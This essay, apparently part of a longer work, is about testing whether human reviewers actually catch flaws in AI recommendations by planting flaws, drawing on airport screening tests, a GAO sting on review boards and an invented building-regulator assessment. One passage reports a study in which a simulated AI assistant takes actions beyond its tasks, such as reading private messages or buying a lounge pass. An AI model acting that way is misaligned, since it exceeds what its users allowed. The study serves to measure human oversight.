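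Research on real decisions is more mixed than Green's pessimism suggests. Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city made decisions worse by overriding the algorithm, but the Dane County judge and the Allegheny County call workers sometimes improved on their tools. These mixed results still support his proposal, because an agency can't know in advance which of these people its own staff will resemble. Evidence of how well staff correct a tool would be hardest to gather for policy advice, but an agency could still test whether its lawyers notice when the AI misreads a statute.

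Some legal scholars reply that improving accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists several others, including treating people with dignity, justifying decisions to them and having someone accountable. A tenant may want to put her case to someone who can understand what living in the building would be like. Voters can remove a minister who approved a bad rule, and a parliament can question that minister, even if the minister's review never improved a recommendation.

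This reply is stronger for ministers than for junior reviewers. A minister can decide whether to buy the system, how many lawyers check its work and whether to stop using it, so it is fair to hold the minister responsible for the results. A lawyer who has 15 minutes for each repeal controls none of those things, so naming that lawyer as the accountable human mainly gives the department someone to blame.

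## Tests with planted flaws and the design of a full assessment

Ben Green wants agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. This is hard with real recommendations, because usually nobody knows which ones were flawed. Testers can get around this by planting the flaws themselves. Suppose they take 20 sound recommendations and put one error in each, such as a wrong figure in a cost table. If the ratifying body rejects or corrects 16 of them, its detection rate for errors of that kind is 80%. Unlike an overturn rate, this measures detection directly. Testers also have to submit sound recommendations, to measure how often the body wrongly rejects them.

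### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airports have long tested their X-ray screeners this way. Software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the software immediately reveals whether it added the item. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

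In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 of these tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took over four years. The researchers compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their baggage. Screeners found 79% of the real items. Those who caught more of the fictional items also caught more of the real ones, so the planted images measure a relevant skill.

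But the screeners scored higher on the fictional items than on the real ones. In an earlier study at another airport, screeners thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. Some screeners may also have learned to recognise images they had seen before. Average scores rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill rather than familiarity. They also had no usable data on false alarms, because the software didn't separate them from justified stops for things like oversized bottles.

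Planting images also changes how screeners work. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and real bombs almost never do, so adding fictional ones may keep screeners alert. A board that expects an occasional planted flaw might also read its papers more carefully. That would be good for the public, but the results would then apply only to boards that know about the tests.

Comparing individuals takes many tests. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

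*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

At the European airport, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 if the images were hard enough. By the formula, 20 images would give only 0.32, so about two-thirds of the variation between screeners would be luck. A board tested with 20 planted flaws can learn roughly how well it does as a group, but it shouldn't use the results to rank its members.

Undercover tests in the US had much worse results. Fortune (2015) reported that testers got weapons and fake explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 trials. In a later round, the failure rate was about 80%, according to a source cited by Fortune (2017), and the causes included equipment and procedures as well as screeners. The American testers were trying to beat the whole checkpoint, so American screeners were not necessarily that much worse than the European ones. A board's score will likewise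 depend on how well the testers hide the flaws.

### A fake medical trial before three boards

A closer precedent is a test of US institutional review boards, which must approve most trials of drugs and medical devices on people. In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) told Congress that investigators from its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had invented a device company and a researcher with a forged medical licence. They sent three real boards a trial plan to pour a litre of untested gel into women's abdomens after surgery. The plan did not specify who would do this.

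A board run by the company Coast IRB approved the plan unanimously after minor edits and described it in its minutes as "probably very safe". The other two boards asked for so much evidence, including results from animal tests, that the investigators gave up. A member of one called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three boards questioned the forged licence, so even the two careful boards missed one kind of flaw.

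The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the record of a 2009 hearing, reports that Coast's chair voted to approve the plan without reading all of it, relying on a doctor's recommendation. Nobody checked whether regulators had cleared the gel. Records Coast gave the committee listed 356 approvals out of 356 proposals, with one dissent in 2,492 votes, although its chief executive, Daniel Dueber, disputed the count.

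Those 356 approvals alone don't prove that Coast was careless, but the fake plan showed that Coast could approve a dangerous proposal. Coast's staff could have caught it. When the committee asked for documents months later, the staff established within hours that the plan was fake.

Dueber complained that the investigators had tested only three boards. This criticism was fair, since they had picked boards with light paperwork, and the test can't show how common such lapses were. He also objected to the deception. According to Medical Device Daily (2009), he said the company had spent more than $100,000 defending itself and laid off at least five people. CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* reports that Coast closed after the US drug regulator sent it a warning letter listing five "serious violations".

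### Approving an AI agent's actions one by one

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) used the same method to test people who approve AI actions. One group of 34 people supervised a simulated AI assistant that handled their email, their calendar and a trip, and they had to allow or deny each of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the participants had set. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

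The group allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions, or 40.3%, so its detection rate was just under 60%. It denied about 6% of the necessary actions. Together these rates give a sensitivity of about 1.8 on the scale from signal detection theory, well below the imaginary Body B's 2.9 but far above what a rubber stamp would score.

The result depends on what counts as a flaw. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm their flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many travellers might welcome. Excluding that action lowers the share allowed to 32%. Only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

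Another group of 35 people first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an overreaching action, they approved it 67% of the time. Yan can't say why this group approved more than the first. Yan also recruited some of its members later, without random assignment, but the result was similar when they were excluded. Both groups said they felt in control. A department that promises its AI system will always ask a human may therefore be promising less oversight than it seems.

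The participants were ordinary people online who had no money or data at risk and took about 11 minutes. A board with staff and several days to read should do better, although the flaws planted in the material it reviews would also be harder to find.

### How many planted flaws a test needs

If a body's true detection rate is *d*, the chance that it misses all of *n* independent flaws is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with catching none of 20, a tester sets that chance at 5%:

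(1 − *d*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *d* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%.

A body that catches none of 20 planted flaws is very unlikely to catch more than about 14% of similar ones. If it catches none of seven, its true catch rate could still be as high as 35%. Coast was tested on a single flaw and missed it, so its rate could still be as high as 95%, and the case against it rests more on its minutes and emails than on that miss.

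Success is harder to measure precisely. If a body catches 16 of 20 planted flaws, the 95% interval for its true detection rate runs from roughly 56% to 94%. The body isn't a rubber stamp for that kind of flaw, but it could be missing almost half of them or hardly any. Testers need about 60 flaws to estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points. Showing that a reform had raised detection from 60% to 80% would take about 80 flaws before the reform and 80 after.

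A board that makes eight decisions a year can't get these numbers from its live work. If 5% of the recommendations it receives are flawed, it will receive no flawed ones in two years out of three, and will need about 50 years to receive 20. Even if a quarter were flawed, it would need ten years, and experts would have to find the flaws first.

### Assessing an invented regulator

Suppose a building regulator has a five-member board that approves or refuses changes to building rules. An AI system recommends eight changes a year. The national audit office assesses the board over two years, which gives it 16 live decisions to examine. The office also writes 120 simulated proposals, which the board considers in twelve one-day workshops.

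Sixty of the simulated proposals contain one planted flaw each, and 40 are sound. Twenty of the flaws are factual, such as a cost table that leaves out half the buildings. Another 20 are legal, such as a missing exception in a statute.

The other 20 flaws concern values. The testers judge these against the board's own commitments, because they can't simply call a trade-off wrong. For example, if the board has published a policy that no change may make escape harder for disabled residents in order to save money, a recommendation that does so without disclosing it is flawed by the board's own standard. This approach doesn't test whether the commitments themselves are wise.

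**Opposite recommendations.** The office writes the remaining 20 proposals as ten matched pairs, all about trade-offs on which the board has no policy. One pair might cover stairwells in student housing and corridors in small hotels, which experts consider equally close calls. A coin flip decides for which proposal the system recommends relaxing the rule and for which it recommends leaving the rule alone, much as the agent in the farming trial took sides at random. The board sees the two proposals in each pair months apart.

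**Independent first judgments.** For a random half of the flawed proposals, members first read the case papers without the recommendation and privately record a decision. If they later miss the flaw, the office can tell whether they couldn't see it on their own or stopped acting on it after reading the AI's advice. The office asks for first judgments on only half because writing down an opinion may change how people respond to advice.

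**Unannounced tests.** People probably read more carefully in a workshop than during routine work, so the office slips four more proposals with factual flaws into the board's normal papers. *Human review*, part of the audit guidance from the UK's data regulator, the ICO, similarly suggests "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information to check that human reviewers' input is meaningful.

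Planting flaws is the riskiest part of the assessment, because a planted flaw could become a real rule. To prevent this, the office keeps a sealed list of the fake proposals and checks every rule against it before the rule can take effect. The office also tells the board about each fake as soon as the board has voted on it. The check delays every real rule by a day or so. Members might also waste the fire service's time by phoning about a fake proposal, so the office has to warn a contact there, which increases the chance of a leak.

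To avoid the resentment that Coast felt, members agree to unannounced tests when they join the board, and the office publishes no individual scores. Consent makes the tests a little less realistic, but airport screeners also know that the software tests them and still miss some of the images.

For live decisions, outside experts examine all 16 recommendations without knowing which ones the board approved, because checking only the rejected ones would miss flaws in those that passed. The office also looks for substantive changes that it can trace to a member's question, rather than grading speeches with a measure such as the Discourse Quality Index. It also counts the decisions for which independent information arrived before the vote.

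**Outcomes.** Members and the AI system each record estimates of a change's cost and how many people it will affect. After five years the office compares the estimates with what happened. Sixteen decisions are too few to show who forecasts better, but if a rule failed in a way nobody had thought of, testers can plant that kind of flaw in the next round of tests.

At half an hour for each of the 120 proposals, the workshops take 60 hours of each member's time. Writing the proposals takes 120 days if a specialist needs a day for each. A smaller regulator could start with only 20 proposals that contain the kind of flaw it worries about most and 20 sound ones.

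### Reading a mixed result

All the results below are invented.

| Measure | Invented result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Factual flaws caught in workshops | 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% |
| Legal flaws caught in workshops | 0 of 20 | At most 14% |
| Value flaws caught in workshops | 9 of 20 | 23% to 68% |
| Sound proposals rejected in workshops | 2 of 40 | 1% to 17% |
| Pairs in which the board followed both opposite recommendations | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
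| Factual flaws caught in ordinary papers | 1 of 4 | 1% to 81% |
| Flawed live recommendations rejected or corrected | 1 of 4 | 1% to 81% |
| Live decisions with independent information before the vote | 5 of 16 | Complete count |
| Live proposals changed in substance after a member's question | 2 of 16 | Complete count |

The board caught 25 of the 60 flaws in the workshops, or 42%, but that average is a poor guide to its performance on real recommendations because it depends on the mix of flaws. If four-fifths of the flaws in real recommendations were legal and the rest were evenly split between facts and values, the board would catch only about 12% of them.

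The board can find factual errors, but it is less clear whether it usually does. A board with a true detection rate of 80% would catch at most one of the four errors in its ordinary papers only about 3% of the time. At a true rate of 56%, the bottom of the interval, the figure would be 23%. The low score could be bad luck, but it is a good reason to run more unannounced tests and to ask whether members have enough time between meetings.

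The board looks like a rubber stamp on legal questions, but the office should ask who is responsible for legal review before concluding that it is one. The regulator's lawyers, who didn't attend the workshops, check real proposals before the board sees them. The board could reasonably rely on their review if they caught 18 of the same 20 flaws. But if they caught only three because they assumed the board would check again, nobody would really be reviewing the proposals for legal flaws.

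First judgments help most with the value flaws. Suppose members recorded first judgments on ten cases with such flaws, and a majority wanted to refuse eight. After reading the system's recommendations, the board refused only four. The members had seen the conflict with their own policy, but the AI's argument apparently persuaded them anyway, so more training in spotting such conflicts would do little good. The regulator could instead have the system set out the case for each option without recommending one, then test whether the board keeps to its policy more often.

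The seven pairs in which the board followed both recommendations fit that explanation. In the other three pairs, it made the same decision both times, so the influence of the recommendation was 70 percentage points. Ten pairs give only a rough estimate, and following advice on a close call can be sensible. But the result means that whoever configures the system strongly influences how the regulator trades safety against cost, and the regulator should know who that is.

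The live decisions add little to the estimate of the detection rate, because the board caught one of only four flawed recommendations, which is compatible with almost any rate. The live decisions are still useful for checking that the simulations resemble real work. If the experts found that the live flaws were mostly missing studies, and the testers had planted no flaws of that kind, the 80% score on factual flaws would be weak evidence of how well the board detects real flaws.

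### When scores carry rewards

Once a score affects budgets or reputations, people have reasons to improve it without improving their judgment. An overturn quota and a minimum detection rate for planted flaws both have this problem, because a board can meet either target by rejecting more recommendations, whether or not they are flawed.

A fairer score is the detection rate minus the false-rejection rate. The hypothetical board, with a detection rate of 42% and a false-rejection rate of 5%, scores 37 points. A board that rejects everything or approves everything scores zero. This score weights the two rates equally, so a regulator that is more concerned about approving dangerous rules than about delaying sound ones should choose different weights before it sees the results.

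Members could also learn to recognise the tests. Planted flaws might be oddly neat, or the fake proposals might mention towns that don't exist. The testers can reduce this risk by using mistakes that AI systems have made, having the same people write both the flawed and the sound proposals, and replacing old proposals. After each unannounced test, they can also ask members which of the recent papers they thought were fake. If members guess well, the office should discount the scores. New material costs money every year, and harder flaws make scores difficult to compare over time unless the testers keep reusing a few secret items.

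The regulator shouldn't write its own test, since its staff could choose flaws that they know the board will find. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations criticised the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, on similar grounds and argued that such tests should be independent. According to GAO (2019), the TSA itself identified deficiencies in 2015 in its covert testing. But an outside tester may know less about building rules and could plant a "flaw" that turns out to be correct, so a second expert should check every item before the test.

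Testing is also easy to neglect. GAO's *Aviation Security*, from 2016, found that nearly 14% of US airports had sent in no results from planted images in one year, and that the TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had reported. More recently, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that the agency had still not responded five months after undercover tests raised serious concerns about checkpoint screening. The invented regulator should therefore decide before the first workshop who must respond to the findings and by when, and what it will stop approving if the board fails.
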